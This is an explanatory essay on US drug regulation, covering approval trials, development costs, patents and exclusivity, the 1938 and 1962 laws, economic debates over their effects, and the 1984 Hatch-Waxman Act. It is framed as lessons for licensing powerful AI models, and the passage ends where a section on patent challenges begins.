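# Lessons from drug regulation for governing powerful technologies: how approval rules and market incentives interact

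## How a medicine is approved and how its developer is paid

Drug regulation is the law that determines which medicines companies may sell and what evidence they must provide. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) administers it in the United States, and the European Medicines Agency has a corresponding role in the European Union. A company must test a new medicine at its own expense and submit the results to the regulator, which may refuse to approve it. If the regulator approves the medicine, rivals usually may not sell copies for some years, and the company has to cover the cost of the tests from its profits in those years. Few products reach the market. The FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025, according to *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025*, compared with about 50 a year between 2018 and 2024.

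In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) cite several proposals to license the most capable AI models much as the FDA approves drugs, and observe that the comparison has so far relied mostly on vague metaphor. The details of how drugs are approved and paid for are easier to see by following a single drug.

### From laboratory to pharmacy

A drug starts as a molecule that shows a promising effect in a test tube. Its developer then tests it in animals, usually of several species, to see whether the effect also occurs in a living body and what dose is harmful. Around this time, before any person has taken the drug, the company also applies for patents. *D3 Receptor-Targeted Cariprazine*, an account of how one antipsychotic came to market, explains that companies apply this early because they don't want to begin the expensive work that follows without protection.

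Before testing the drug in people, the company must file an "investigational new drug" application, which the FDA has 30 days to review, according to Biotility's *Drug Development Overview*, a University of Florida teaching page. If the agency does not object, human trials begin, normally in three phases.

Phase 1 trials test for basic toxicity, mostly in healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials test the drug in patients with the disease, checking for early signs that it works and for short-term side effects. Phase 3 trials test it in many more patients, typically by giving some the drug and others a placebo or the existing treatment. The regulator bases its decision mainly on large controlled studies called pivotal trials, which are usually part of phase 3.

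The averages below come from *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024), which drew on trial registries, FDA databases and contracts for trials between 2000 and 2018.

| Stage | People per trial | Length in months | Share that go on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animals | none | 31.2 | 68.0% |
| Phase 1 | 51 | 27.8 | 60.2% |
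| Phase 2 | 235 | 34.0 | 35.9% |
| Phase 3 | 630 | 38.0 | 65.5% |
| FDA review | none | 16.2 | 88.3% (approved) |

Of 1,000 drugs that enter phase 1, about 602 reach phase 2, 216 reach phase 3, 142 reach the FDA as applications and 125, or one in eight, win approval. Multiplying the same study's phase-by-phase rates gives odds of approval of about one in seventeen for cancer drugs and about one in four for drugs against blood disorders. Sertkaya and colleagues finished their analysis in October 2020, so the figures describe the drugs of the last two decades better than those now entering trials. A 2026 review, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, reports that molecules found with the help of AI pass phase 1 nearly 90% of the time. In phase 2, where a drug first has to work in sick people, they pass only about 40% of the time, which is close to the historical average.

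If phase 3 succeeds, the company submits a very large application containing its trial results and data on how it will manufacture the drug. The FDA then takes a little over a year to decide. Companies know roughly what the agency will accept and abandon most weak candidates long before applying, so the fact that it approves nearly nine in ten applications does not show that it is lenient.

After approval, the company must still report injuries that doctors and patients connect with the drug, open its factories to inspectors and, often, run further studies (phase 4). The regulator can order new warnings or take the drug off the market. These duties are harder to enforce than the ones before approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies (31%).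 A company that skips a trial before approval can't sell the drug, but after approval it already has its revenue, and a regulator that withdrew a useful drug over a late study would hurt the patients who take it.

### Testing joined to a veto

Carpenter and Ezell call the core of this system approval regulation. A regulator requires a firm to test a product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step. Approval regulation needs both the testing and the decision. A city that caps the number of taxi licences controls entry to a market without learning anything about the taxis. A government can also require tests without making approval depend on the results, as a 2023 US executive order did when it obliged AI developers to report certain results to regulators.

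A firm would usually launch a product on less evidence than a regulator wants to see, so the possibility of refusal makes it test more, and by methods the regulator recognises. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main cost of an approval system lies in the experiments that come before the decision. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that the application and review take up 1.5% of what a company spends on a successful drug, while the three phases of human trials take up 68%. Not all of that 68% is a cost of regulation, since a careful company would run some trials even if no law required them. It is hard to know how much testing it would do, because hardly any company now has that choice.

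Carpenter and Ezell also observe that companies that expect to seek more approvals have good reason to deal honestly with the FDA. A drug company makes more from its newest products than from its old ones, partly because patents expire, so its future depends on continuing to win approvals. A good reputation with the FDA may improve the chance of its next approval and shorten the wait. The incentive should be weaker for a company with one drug and no others in development. The record on follow-up studies suggests that the incentive does not lead even established firms to meet every obligation.

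### The regulator's two errors

A regulator with the power to refuse products can make two kinds of mistake. It can approve a harmful or useless product (a wrongful approval), or it can reject or delay a good one (a wrongful refusal). With the same evidence, a stricter standard means fewer wrongful approvals but more wrongful refusals. More evidence reduces both, but it takes years to collect, and patients whom the drug would have helped go without it in the meantime.

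Wrongful approvals are much easier to see than wrongful delays. The people a bad drug injures can be identified, because they have prescriptions for it and doctors who noticed something odd. When a patient dies while a good drug is still in trials, the death certificate lists the disease as the cause. Suppose a drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and the regulator asks for one more year of testing. A statistician could estimate the loss, but no family could know that their relative's death was among the 1,000. An approved drug that killed 100 people would lead to lawsuits and hearings.

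The AI Now Institute, an AI policy research group, describes the early history of the US FDA as a series of scandals that each led to a new law. The 1938 law followed the deaths of more than a hundred people from a poisonous elixir. The 1962 law, which required companies to prove that their drugs work, followed the birth defects caused by thalidomide. This history gives officials reason to fear wrongly approving a drug more than wrongly refusing one.

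The FDA also faces pressure to approve drugs, so the pressure towards caution does not establish that it is too cautious on balance. A developer knows exactly what it has lost when a drug is refused and can lobby, as can patient associations. The same history attributes a later law, the 21st Century Cures Act, to pressure from industry and Congress for faster approvals. Whether the two pressures cancel out is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between headache drugs and drugs for fatal cancers.

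### Paying for proof

Once a drug is approved, another company can often work out how to make it for a small fraction of what the developer spent. Showing that the drug works was the expensive part, and that knowledge helps anyone who sells the same molecule. If rivals could enter at once, competition would push the price down towards the cost of manufacture, and the developer could never earn back what it spent on trials. A company that foresaw this would not run the trials. Approval rules make the problem worse because they increase what a company must spend before it can sell the drug.

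Governments respond by holding back the copies for a time, and they have two legal instruments for doing so.

A patent is a right to stop others from making or selling an invention. A patent office grants it because the invention is new, and does not assess whether the drug cures patients. In the United States, a patent lasts twenty years from the application. Companies apply before human trials begin, and the trials and review take about eight years. That leaves perhaps twelve years of protection when sales start, called the effective patent life, before any extension the law allows for the lost time. The owner has to enforce the patent in court, where a rival may argue that the office should never have granted it.

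Under regulatory exclusivity, the drug regulator will not approve a competing copy of a drug for a fixed period after approving the original. Slow trials do not shorten this period, because it starts at approval, and the developer does not have to sue to enforce it. Exclusivity can also protect a drug that is too old or too obvious to patent. It relies on the FDA's veto, which exists to keep unproven drugs off the market. If companies could sell drugs without approval, the FDA could not block cheaper copies of proven drugs by withholding it.

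Patents and exclusivity often run at the same time. Neither prevents a competitor from developing a different molecule for the same disease. When both have ended, or a court has struck down the patents, other companies may sell copies, called generics. The regulator approves generics if their makers prove that they act the same way in the body as the original, without requiring new trials of whether they work.

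### What an approved drug costs

How much protection a developer needs depends on how much money it has to recover. This includes its spending on both the drug that succeeds and the ones that failed, plus a return for investors for the years when their money earned nothing.

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a candidate eight years before approval. If investors could have earned, say, 10.5% a year on something else of similar risk, the $100 million would have grown to 100 × 1.105⁸, or about $222 million, by the date of approval. This is the capitalised cost, meaning the money spent plus the return it could have earned elsewhere until the product was approved. The company doesn't spend the extra $122 million, but investors who do not expect to earn it will put their money somewhere else. If only one candidate in eight succeeds, the approved drug has to pay for all eight, at a total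 cost of about $1.8 billion.

The example is simplified. In practice, developers spend in stages, and many candidates fail early, before much money has been spent. But it shows how the success rate and the wait affect the total. If one candidate in four succeeded instead of one in eight, the cost per approval would halve, to about $0.9 billion. Cutting two years from the wait would reduce it only to about $1.5 billion. One extra year of waiting would add nearly $190 million, so a regulator's decision that delays approval can be expensive even if the fees are low.

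Researchers have tried for decades to measure what it costs to develop a drug, and the best-known estimate is also the highest of the recent ones. In *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) surveyed ten multinational drug companies about 106 of their own compounds that entered human trials between 1995 and 2007. Including failures, the estimated cash outlay per approved drug was $1,395 million, and the capitalised cost was $2,558 million.

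For *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine*, Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) instead used the financial reports that listed companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They found usable figures for 63 of the 355 drugs that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018. The journal published two notices of errors in the study's data in September 2022, which is a reason to treat the numbers from its abstract, given below, with some caution.

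The newest estimate comes from the research organisation RAND. In *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025) used the filings of 268 companies to work out the monthly cost of keeping one patient in a trial. They then counted the patient-months in the trials of 38 drugs the FDA approved in 2019.

| Study | Sample | Return assumed per year | Median cost per approval | Mean cost per approval |
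|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues | 106 compounds from 10 firms, confidential survey | 10.5% | not given | $2,558m (2013 dollars) |
| Wouters and colleagues | 63 drugs from 47 firms, public filings | 10.5% | $985m | $1,336m (2018 dollars) |
| Sertkaya and colleagues | model built from trial contracts, 2000–2018 | 11% | not given | $879m (2018 dollars) |
| Mulcahy and colleagues | 38 drugs, public filings and trial records | 8.1% | $708m | $1,310m (2019 dollars) |

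Part of the gap arises because the researchers counted different firms' drugs. Large firms that developed their own compounds supplied the data for the highest figure, while the public filings cover mainly smaller firms and include many drugs for rare diseases. Estimates of trial costs differ too. DiMasi and colleagues estimate that a company spends $255 million on phase 3 for each drug that enters it, while Sertkaya and colleagues, who built their figure from negotiated contracts, estimate $89 million. Outsiders cannot check the larger number, because the companies' data are confidential. Industry grants also partly fund the Tufts University centre that ran the survey, although the centre took no outside money for this study. LSE's *Average cost of developing a new drug*, the London School of Economics' announcement of the 2020 study, makes the same complaint about most earlier estimates,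 though LSE was promoting its own researcher's rival figure.

Estimates of what a drug costs to develop depend as much on the choice of average as on the choice of data. A few very expensive drugs pull the mean far above the cost of a typical drug. When Mulcahy and colleagues left out two of their 38 drugs, the mean fell from $1.31 billion to $950 million. They suggest that policy discussion should focus on the median, which seems right for the cost of a typical drug. But the industry has to recover everything it spends, including what it spends on the most expensive drugs, so the mean is the better guide to whether the rewards are large enough overall.

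The studies agree much more closely on what makes up the cost. In Sertkaya and colleagues' model, the company spends $173 million on the successful drug itself. Including the cost of failures raises that to $516 million, and adding the cost of capital brings it to $879 million. *R&D Costs of New Medicines*, a survey of such estimates, found that the cost of capital made up between 33% and 51% of the total in four studies.

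Sums of this size affect who can take part. The twenty largest companies in the RAND sample accounted for 81% of patient-months in 2019, and smaller firms paid about 38% more per patient-month. Yet small and medium-sized companies received 64% of the FDA's approvals of new molecules in 2018, according to a report that Sertkaya and colleagues cite. But small companies often need a bigger partner's money to run large international phase 3 trials.

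The length of protection also affects the price. To recover the worked example's $1.8 billion at the same 10.5% rate, a company needs to earn about $296 million a year above the cost of making and selling the drug if it has ten protected years, and about $414 million if it has six. If the disease has 5,000 patients, the ten-year figure is roughly $59,000 per patient per year.

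## The US laws of 1938 and 1962: proof before sale

Congress gave the FDA its power over medicines in stages. Under a 1906 law, officials could act against a drug only after it was on sale. A 1938 law let them keep a new drug off the market if they thought it unsafe, and amendments in 1962 also required makers to prove that new drugs worked. Economists still disagree about whether the 1962 step helped patients. Its critics point to the drugs that companies stopped bringing to market. Its defenders answer that although the rule restricts the market, it also supports it, because doctors and patients would be slow to trust new drugs without that proof.

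### Deaths from an untested solvent

The 1906 act mostly concerned labels and did not require any testing. According to the AI Now Institute, a drug that differed from the standard recipe had to be labeled as different, and the Division of Chemistry in the Department of Agriculture, the forerunner of the FDA, enforced the rule. The FDA asked for a complete revision of the act in 1933, and the bill spent five years in Congress.

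In 1937 Massengill, a Tennessee drug company, developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, the first of the sulfa drugs against bacterial infection. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the solvent made up 72% of the product, and the company's laboratory checked only appearance, taste and fragrance before Massengill shipped 240 gallons across the country. The product killed 107 people, many of them children, according to the FDA's timeline of food and drug law.

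Before the 1938 law, selling a poisonous medicine was not in itself illegal. FDA staff could seize Massengill's product only because the company had called it an "elixir", a name reserved for drugs containing ethanol, and it contained none. If the label had said "solution", the agency would have had no legal grounds to seize it. The seizures may have saved as many as 4,000 lives.

By 1937 the two sides had settled most of their arguments over the new law, but Congress had stalled, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), an article in the FDA's magazine. The deaths got the bill moving. The public outcry also reshaped its drug provisions, according to *Part II*, an official FDA history of the 1938 act. The act required a company to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The FDA had 60 days to object, which it could extend to 180. If it did not object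 in time, the company could start selling.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The 1962 law grew out of an inquiry into drug prices. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver's antitrust subcommittee opened hearings on the drug industry, and witnesses described companies making small changes to existing drugs, patenting the results and promoting them with exaggerated claims. A former medical director of a drug company told the senators that firms "market so many of their failures". Kefauver concluded that a regulator could check companies' claims more cheaply than patients could by trying the drugs. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that Congress would have agreed with him without thalidomide.

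Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in Europe also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist at the FDA, reviewed the application to sell it in the United States. She did not think the company's data showed that it was safe, so she asked for more. By late 1961 it was clear that the drug caused severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application, according to Global Health NOW, a public health news site.

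So the 1938 law had been enough to keep thalidomide off the American market. Its weak point was experimental use, which hardly any rules governed, and the company had already given the drug to some American physicians for that purpose.

The amendments of October 1962 dealt with that gap and much else. A company now had to send the FDA a plan before testing a drug in people, and the agency could change or stop the trial. Of the new rules, this one responded most directly to the thalidomide disaster. A company also had to supply "substantial evidence", from adequate and well-controlled studies, that the drug did what the company claimed for it. This requirement came from Kefauver's hearings about wasted money. The FDA also took over the regulation of prescription drug advertising.

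The 1962 law also changed what happened if the agency did nothing, which attracted less attention but may have mattered as much. The drug would once have gone on sale, but now it stayed off the market. An official with doubts no longer had to act before a deadline, and the company bore the cost of any delay. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, estimated that the average time to approve a new drug rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, though they call the data crude. Some of that increase must come from the larger applications officials had to read.

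### Testing the drugs already on sale

The new law also applied to some 4,000 drugs still on the market that the FDA had cleared between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety alone. The agency hired the National Academy of Sciences to judge whether they worked. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, thirty panels of six experts reviewed about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses from June 1966 to June 1969. They rated only 12% of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed.

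A drug among the other 88% could still have worked for some of its approved uses, because a single failed use kept it out of the top group. The average formulation had nearly five approved uses. If each drug had five uses and each use had a 65% chance of passing, only about 12% of drugs would pass on all five. The panels also relied on data that the companies submitted, and few companies had run controlled trials before the law required them, so a claim could fail for lack of evidence even if it was true.

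Still, doctors had prescribed many of these products for ten or twenty years without finding out which claims were true. A drug for a condition that usually clears up by itself will look effective to the doctor who prescribes it, and only a comparison with untreated patients can show whether it works.

### Peltzman's estimate of the loss

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the first serious attempt to add up the costs and benefits of the 1962 law. He started with counts of new drugs. In the table, a "new chemical entity" is a drug with a single active compound that no company had sold before. The other new drugs were mostly combinations of existing compounds, plus copies under new brand names.

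| Average per year | 1951–54 | 1955–58 | 1959–62 | 1963–66 | 1967–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 39.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
| Other new drugs | 303.0 | 351.5 | 239.3 | 120.0 | 68.8 |

A fall after a law need not be the law's doing, so Peltzman built a model of how many new chemical entities companies would have introduced without it. He assumed that companies want a certain number of drugs on the market, which rises with the number of prescriptions and with spending on doctors. Each year they close part of the gap between that number and the drugs already available:

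n = k(N\* − N)

Here n is the number of new drugs in a year, N\* the number companies want on the market, N the number already there, and k the share of the gap between N\* and N that companies close in one year. Peltzman fitted the model to the years 1948 to 1962 and estimated k at about two thirds. At that rate, if companies wanted 1,060 drugs on the market and had 1,000, they would introduce about 40 that year.

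Peltzman then put the prescription and spending figures for the years after 1962 into the same equation. It predicted 41 new chemical entities a year, almost the same as before the law. Companies introduced about 16. He attributed the whole difference of 25 a year to the amendments.

Fewer new drugs could still be good for patients if the missing ones were useless, so Peltzman next tried to value what patients had lost. Economists measure the benefit of a product by consumer surplus, which is the most buyers would have paid minus what they did pay. A patient who would have paid $5 for a prescription and got it for $3 gains $2, and loses that $2 if the drug never appears. From sales and prices in about fifty classes of drug, Peltzman estimated that the new chemical entities introduced in a single year gave buyers $51.9 million of surplus annually before the law and $9.9 million after it. The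 $42 million difference would recur every year for as long as people used the drugs. At an interest rate of 10%, those yearly losses are worth $420 million in total, and each new year under the law added another loss of the same size.

This assumes that buyers were good judges of what they bought. Peltzman tested the assumption by checking whether doctors turned away from new drugs as they gained experience with them, as they should have if companies had been fooling them before 1962. The new chemical entities of 1960–62 held 8.3% of prescriptions in their classes both one year and four years after launch. He concluded that the waste on ineffective drugs had been trivial, and accounting for it reduced the net loss only slightly, to between $330 million and $400 million a year.

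He also made a harsher estimate, using ratings by experts at the American Medical Association (AMA). If the experts thought a drug was unproven, he counted all spending on it as waste. If they thought it was no better than a cheaper drug, or worse than another one, he counted only the excess over what the same benefit should have cost. By this estimate, the law saved at most $139 million a year. His final figure, which includes a small loss from weaker price competition, was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on the $5 billion Americans spent on drugs each year.

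### How well the estimate holds up

The number of new chemical entities that companies introduced each year fell steeply before the 1962 law, from 63 in 1959 to 27 in 1962, but the four-year averages in the table don't show this. The drop to 16 a year is about 40% measured from 1962 and about 60% measured from the average of the 1950s.

Peltzman answered that the flow of new drugs had always moved in cycles. After a burst of new drugs, the gap in his equation is small, so companies introduce fewer until the market has grown again. His model predicted that the flow would recover to more than 40 a year in the 1960s. He got much the same result when he compared drug classes instead of years. But the time-series model rests on fifteen annual observations, and a model fitted to data that include a dip will naturally account for it. Nor could anyone observe whether the predicted recovery would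 have happened without the 1962 law.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, three economists at Duke University, raised a broader objection in 1978. Peltzman's model includes the demand for drugs but not the difficulty of discovering them, so anything that made discovery harder after 1962 counts as an effect of the law. They suggest that researchers may have used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s, as FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt believed. They also point to safety testing, which was becoming more thorough and expensive everywhere, and to thalidomide itself, which had frightened companies and doctors. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate subcommittee in 1973 that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even if the FDA had done nothing for the next few years.

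To separate these causes, Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, where companies drew on the same science. After thalidomide injured children in Britain, the government responded in 1963 with a committee that reviewed new drugs for safety, but it did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. For about eight years, Britain had something like the American system of 1938. The table gives the number of new drugs discovered and introduced in each country per million dollars of research, in 1963 prices and with a five-year lag between the spending and the drug.

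| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. A domestic efficacy rule did not cause the British fall, so this comparison attributes about a threefold fall in the United States to other causes and leaves a factor of two as a rough measure of the law's effect. Using fuller statistical models, Grabowski and colleagues estimated that regulation multiplied the average cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3 in the decade after 1962, an increase that accounted for more than a third of the total rise in cost.

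Britain followed the same pattern after it began to require proof of efficacy in 1971. Its productivity fell by 58% from the late 1960s, while American productivity fell by 26%.

The British comparison has two weaknesses. British companies that sold drugs in America had to meet American rules, so the 1962 law may have caused some of the British decline, which would make the estimate of the law's effect too low. The British figures also cover only two years before 1962, too few for a reliable long-run comparison. Even so, the comparison seems to be the best evidence available from the period. It suggests that the law substantially raised the cost of new drugs, but it contradicts Peltzman's claim that the law explains the whole decline.

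Grabowski and colleagues did not measure whether patients lost anything from the decline in new drugs, which depends on what the missing drugs would have done. Schmidt argued that the number of important new drugs had held steady and only unimportant ones had disappeared. Grabowski and colleagues replied that experts did not agree on which drugs were important, and that most academic lists showed a decline. New chemical entities launched in 1957–61 accounted for 20% of drug sales, compared with 5.5% for those launched in 1967–71.

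Peltzman's own figures on drug quality favour the law more than he allowed. The AMA's experts had doubts about 16 of the 80 new chemical entities from 1960–62 that they rated (20%), and about nine of the 94 from 1964–70 (just under 10%). The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold of statistical significance, and Peltzman treated the share of poor drugs as unchanged, but the samples were small and a better reading is that the share may well have halved.

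Peltzman's test of whether buyers had been fooled is the weakest part of the study. It relies on doctors discovering within four years that a drug does not work, but the Academy's panels found unproven claims for drugs that doctors had used for much longer. The 16 doubtful drugs lost about 13% of their market share each year, which is some evidence that doctors learned, but at that rate a useless drug would still have half of its original share after five years. The valuation has the same problem, because Peltzman inferred a drug's worth from the purchases of people who may not have been able to judge it. It is also imprecise. One form of his regression implied that a 10% rise in price would reduce a new drug's market share by 7%, the reverse form implied about 70%, and he used the midpoint.

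The two studies of the 1960s also leave out much of what the law was meant to change. Peltzman's main estimate covers only new chemical entities, but the larger fall was in combination products, which the AMA's experts criticised heavily. He analysed drug safety and unusually harmful drugs separately, so the 5% to 10% estimate excludes the benefit of preventing another thalidomide.

### The drug lag

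In the 1970s, the best-known complaint against the FDA was that patients in other countries could buy some new drugs years before Americans could. Such delays are easier to identify than drugs that companies never develop. William Wardell, a researcher at the University of Rochester, called the delay the "drug lag". By his figures, as Peltzman reports them, the United States introduced 1.13 new chemical entities for every one introduced in Britain in 1960–61, and 0.52 in 1966–71.

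American companies took part in the shift. Before 1962 they usually launched their discoveries at home before exporting them. An earlier article by Grabowski and Vernon, *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that a growing share of American discoveries reached Britain before the United States, or reached only Britain. Companies could not export drugs the FDA had not yet approved, so some built factories abroad.

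The same article reports that drug development became more concentrated in large multinational companies after 1962. Unlike a small American firm, a multinational could earn money from a drug abroad while it waited for the FDA. Higher fixed costs would also favor large companies. Before the law, about one in three drugs that entered human trials reached the market. By the end of the 1960s fewer than one in ten did, so a small company with two or three candidates was much less likely to survive.

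Critics have made the drug lag part of a general case against the FDA. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), from a website opposed to the agency's powers, cites the lag, the fall in new drugs after 1962, and the widespread use of approved drugs for purposes the FDA has not approved, and concludes that the agency kills more people than it saves. The lag shows that Americans waited longer for some useful drugs, but it cannot show the net effect by itself, because a country that waits also avoids drugs that turn out badly elsewhere, such as thalidomide. Measuring the net effect would require counting both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals over the same drugs and years.

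### Why sellers might need a regulator

On this view, proof is a cost that the law adds to a market that would otherwise work. The opposing argument starts from a problem that the economist George Akerlof described in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of second-hand cars. Sellers know whether their cars are sound but buyers do not, so buyers will pay only the price of an average car. Owners of good cars then keep them, which lowers the average quality, and the price falls again.

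Useless drugs can drive working ones off the market when patients can't tell them apart. Suppose a course of treatment with a drug that works is worth $100 to a patient and costs $60 to develop and supply, while a useless drug is worth nothing and costs $10. If half the drugs on sale work and nobody can tell which, a course is worth $50 on average, and patients will pay no more than that. A company with a working drug can't cover its $60 and leaves the market. Only useless drugs remain, and once patients realise this they will pay nothing.

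Now suppose a regulator requires proof that a drug works, which adds $15 to the cost of a course. Working drugs then cost $75 a course to supply, and buyers will pay up to $100 because they know what they are getting. Each course produces $25 of value where there was none before. The rule has increased the number of useful drugs, even though it raised costs.

The result depends on what share of drugs worked to begin with. If 80% work, patients will pay up to $80, which is enough to keep the good companies in business. Per hundred courses, the unregulated market then produces 80 gains of $40 and 20 losses of $10, a net gain of $3,000. With compulsory proof, it produces 80 gains of $25, or $2,000. In this example, proof helps when fewer than 60% of drugs work and does harm when more do.

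Katz (2007), in *Pharmaceutical Lemons*, applies the argument to the FDA. He writes that regulation serves the industry by certifying the quality of drugs, which private arrangements could not easily do. This certification makes a new drug more valuable and may encourage companies to develop more drugs. He complains that most studies of the costs and benefits of drug regulation leave this out.

In a footnote, Peltzman suggested that the 1962 law might increase the number of new drugs. A private tester that sold its verdicts to consumers could not stop them from sharing the verdicts for free, and if it charged the drug companies instead, buyers would suspect it of favouring its clients. A government agency avoids both problems, at least in principle. Peltzman treated the question as an empirical one and concluded from the data that the law had reduced the number of new drugs.

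Certification helps buyers judge which drugs to trust, and the trials it requires also produce knowledge that would not otherwise exist. In *The Role of the FDA in Innovation Policy* (2007), the law professor Rebecca Eisenberg argues that drug regulation encourages a valuable kind of innovation, the production of credible information about what drugs do. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Rethinking Pharmaceutical Innovation Policy* describes a drug company as making two products, knowledge of a promising compound and knowledge of whether it is safe and effective. A company already selling a drug has little reason to pay for the second, since a good trial result may raise sales somewhat but a bad one could end them. The 1962 law changed that by requiring trials before a drug could be sold, and the number of clinical trials grew enormously.

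Eisenberg's argument holds even if the market would never have collapsed. Patients might keep buying drugs without evidence, but medicine would still be worse for lacking that evidence.

*Approval Regulation and Endogenous Consumer Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2010) models consumers' confidence in a drug as a result of the approval rule rather than a fixed taste. It is one of the mathematical models on which Carpenter and Ezell base their account of approval regulation. Suppose a patient takes a new, slow-acting antidepressant for two weeks and feels no better. She may stop because she thinks the drug is probably useless, and never find out that it would have worked in the fourth week. She is more likely to continue if she knows that it passed a strict review. Strict approval can therefore increase the use of good drugs and, through their sales, the reward for developing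 them.

### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

Both accounts are consistent with a fall in the number of new drugs after 1962, so that number cannot show which is right. They differ on how well the approved drugs should have sold. If proof created confidence, each approved drug should have sold better and sooner than the typical new drug of the 1950s. If proof was mainly a burden, sales per drug should have stayed about the same.

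The sales figures favour the second account. According to Grabowski and colleagues, average annual sales of a new chemical entity in its first three years rose from $1.7 million for those launched in 1957–61 to $3.2 million for those launched in 1967–71. But the whole market more than doubled in the same period, so the average new drug's share of it went from about 0.09% to about 0.07%. Peltzman found the same stability in prescriptions. Companies also did not manage to charge a higher premium for drugs backed by proof. New drugs cost about 26% more than older ones in the same class in 1960–62, and about 17% more in 1964–69.

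Hospital sales offer another test of whether certification reassured sceptical buyers, because the committees that chose hospitals' drugs were more cautious than ordinary doctors. Before 1962, new chemical entities had 5.6% of hospital sales in their classes a year after launch, compared with 14% of sales outside hospitals. If certification had reassured sceptical buyers, the hospital share should have risen, but it was 4.9% after the law. The share outside hospitals fell to about the same level.

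These results weigh against a strong version of the lemons argument, and so does the fact that the drug market was not collapsing before 1962. Companies introduced 233 new chemical entities in 1957–61, when they had to prove only safety, and doctors prescribed them readily. Today, people buy large quantities of dietary supplements without proof that they work, which suggests that buyers are often too trusting for Akerlof's spiral to start. The harm is then wasted money and missing evidence, as Eisenberg's argument implies.

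The test is not decisive, however, because thalidomide came at the same time as the law. If the disaster made doctors wary of all new drugs, as Lebergott thought, sales per drug might have dropped sharply without the new requirements. In that case, the requirements would have raised confidence even though sales per drug stayed steady. A comparison with Britain could have helped to answer this, since Britain had the disaster without the efficacy rule. Grabowski and colleagues compared how many drugs each country's research produced, but not how quickly British and American doctors took up new drugs.

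Researchers would need a rule change that applied to some products but not to similar ones, with records of sales, injuries and new entrants before and after. The 1962 law applied to every new drug at once. The FDA's later decisions to relax its requirements for only some types of medical device come much closer to that.

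## The 1984 law on patents and generic copies

The trials that Congress made compulsory in 1962 caused two problems over the next twenty years. They used up patent life, so developers had less time to recover higher costs. The FDA also required trials from anyone who wanted to copy a drug, even after its patents had run out. Congress addressed both problems in the Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act of 1984, better known as the Hatch-Waxman Act after its sponsors, Senator Orrin Hatch and Representative Henry Waxman.

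In 1969 the FDA created a short application for copies of pre-1962 drugs that had passed its review of effectiveness, as Hemphill and Sampat explain in *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals* (2025). New trials would have been wasteful and possibly unethical, since they would have denied some patients a treatment already known to work. But the short application did not cover drugs approved after 1962. When patents on those drugs began to expire in the late 1970s, a company that wanted to copy one had to file a full application, as if the drug were new. More than 100 drugs reportedly had no generic competitor even though their patents had expired.

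Developers also complained, in their case that trials used up much of a patent's life. A US patent then lasted 17 years from the day the Patent Office issued it, so a patent issued in 1970 had only 12 years left if the trials ended in 1975. Developers blamed this loss for the fall in new drugs after 1962. The act gave developers and generic manufacturers each part of what they wanted.

### What each side received

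A generic company now files an abbreviated application that relies on the original developer's trials. It must show that its copy contains the same active ingredient and that the body absorbs it at the same rate and to the same extent, which usually takes only a small study in healthy volunteers. It pays the developer nothing for the trial results, whereas a company that copies a pesticide may have to pay for the test data. The act also lets generic companies develop and test a copy while the patents are in force, so they can be ready when the patents end. *What is Hatch Waxman* (2018), a drug industry association's summary, lists this "safe harbor" among the act's main provisions.

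In return, the developer of a drug with a new active ingredient can extend one of its patents. The extension equals half the time spent on human trials plus all the time the FDA took to review the application, minus any delay that was the company's fault. It can't exceed five years, and the extended patent can't run for more than 14 years after the drug's approval.

The law also gave developers regulatory exclusivity. After a drug with a new active ingredient is approved, a generic company must wait five years before applying to copy it, or four years if the company disputes the patents. An improved version of an existing drug, such as a slow-release tablet, gets three years of exclusivity if it needed new clinical trials.

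Hatch-Waxman's route for copies does not cover biological drugs, which companies make in living cells rather than by chemical synthesis. In 2010, Congress created a separate system for these drugs, which bars the FDA from approving a copy until 12 years after it approves the original. Supporters of the longer period argued that patents protect biological drugs less well. A copy, called a biosimilar, is not identical to the original, so it might be similar enough to satisfy the FDA but different enough to avoid the patent.

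### Challenging a patent

Regulatory exclusivity ends on a known date, but the date when patents will stop blocking a copy is harder to predict, because a court may decide that a patent is invalid or does not cover the copy. The act created a procedure for settling such disputes, usually before the copy goes on sale.

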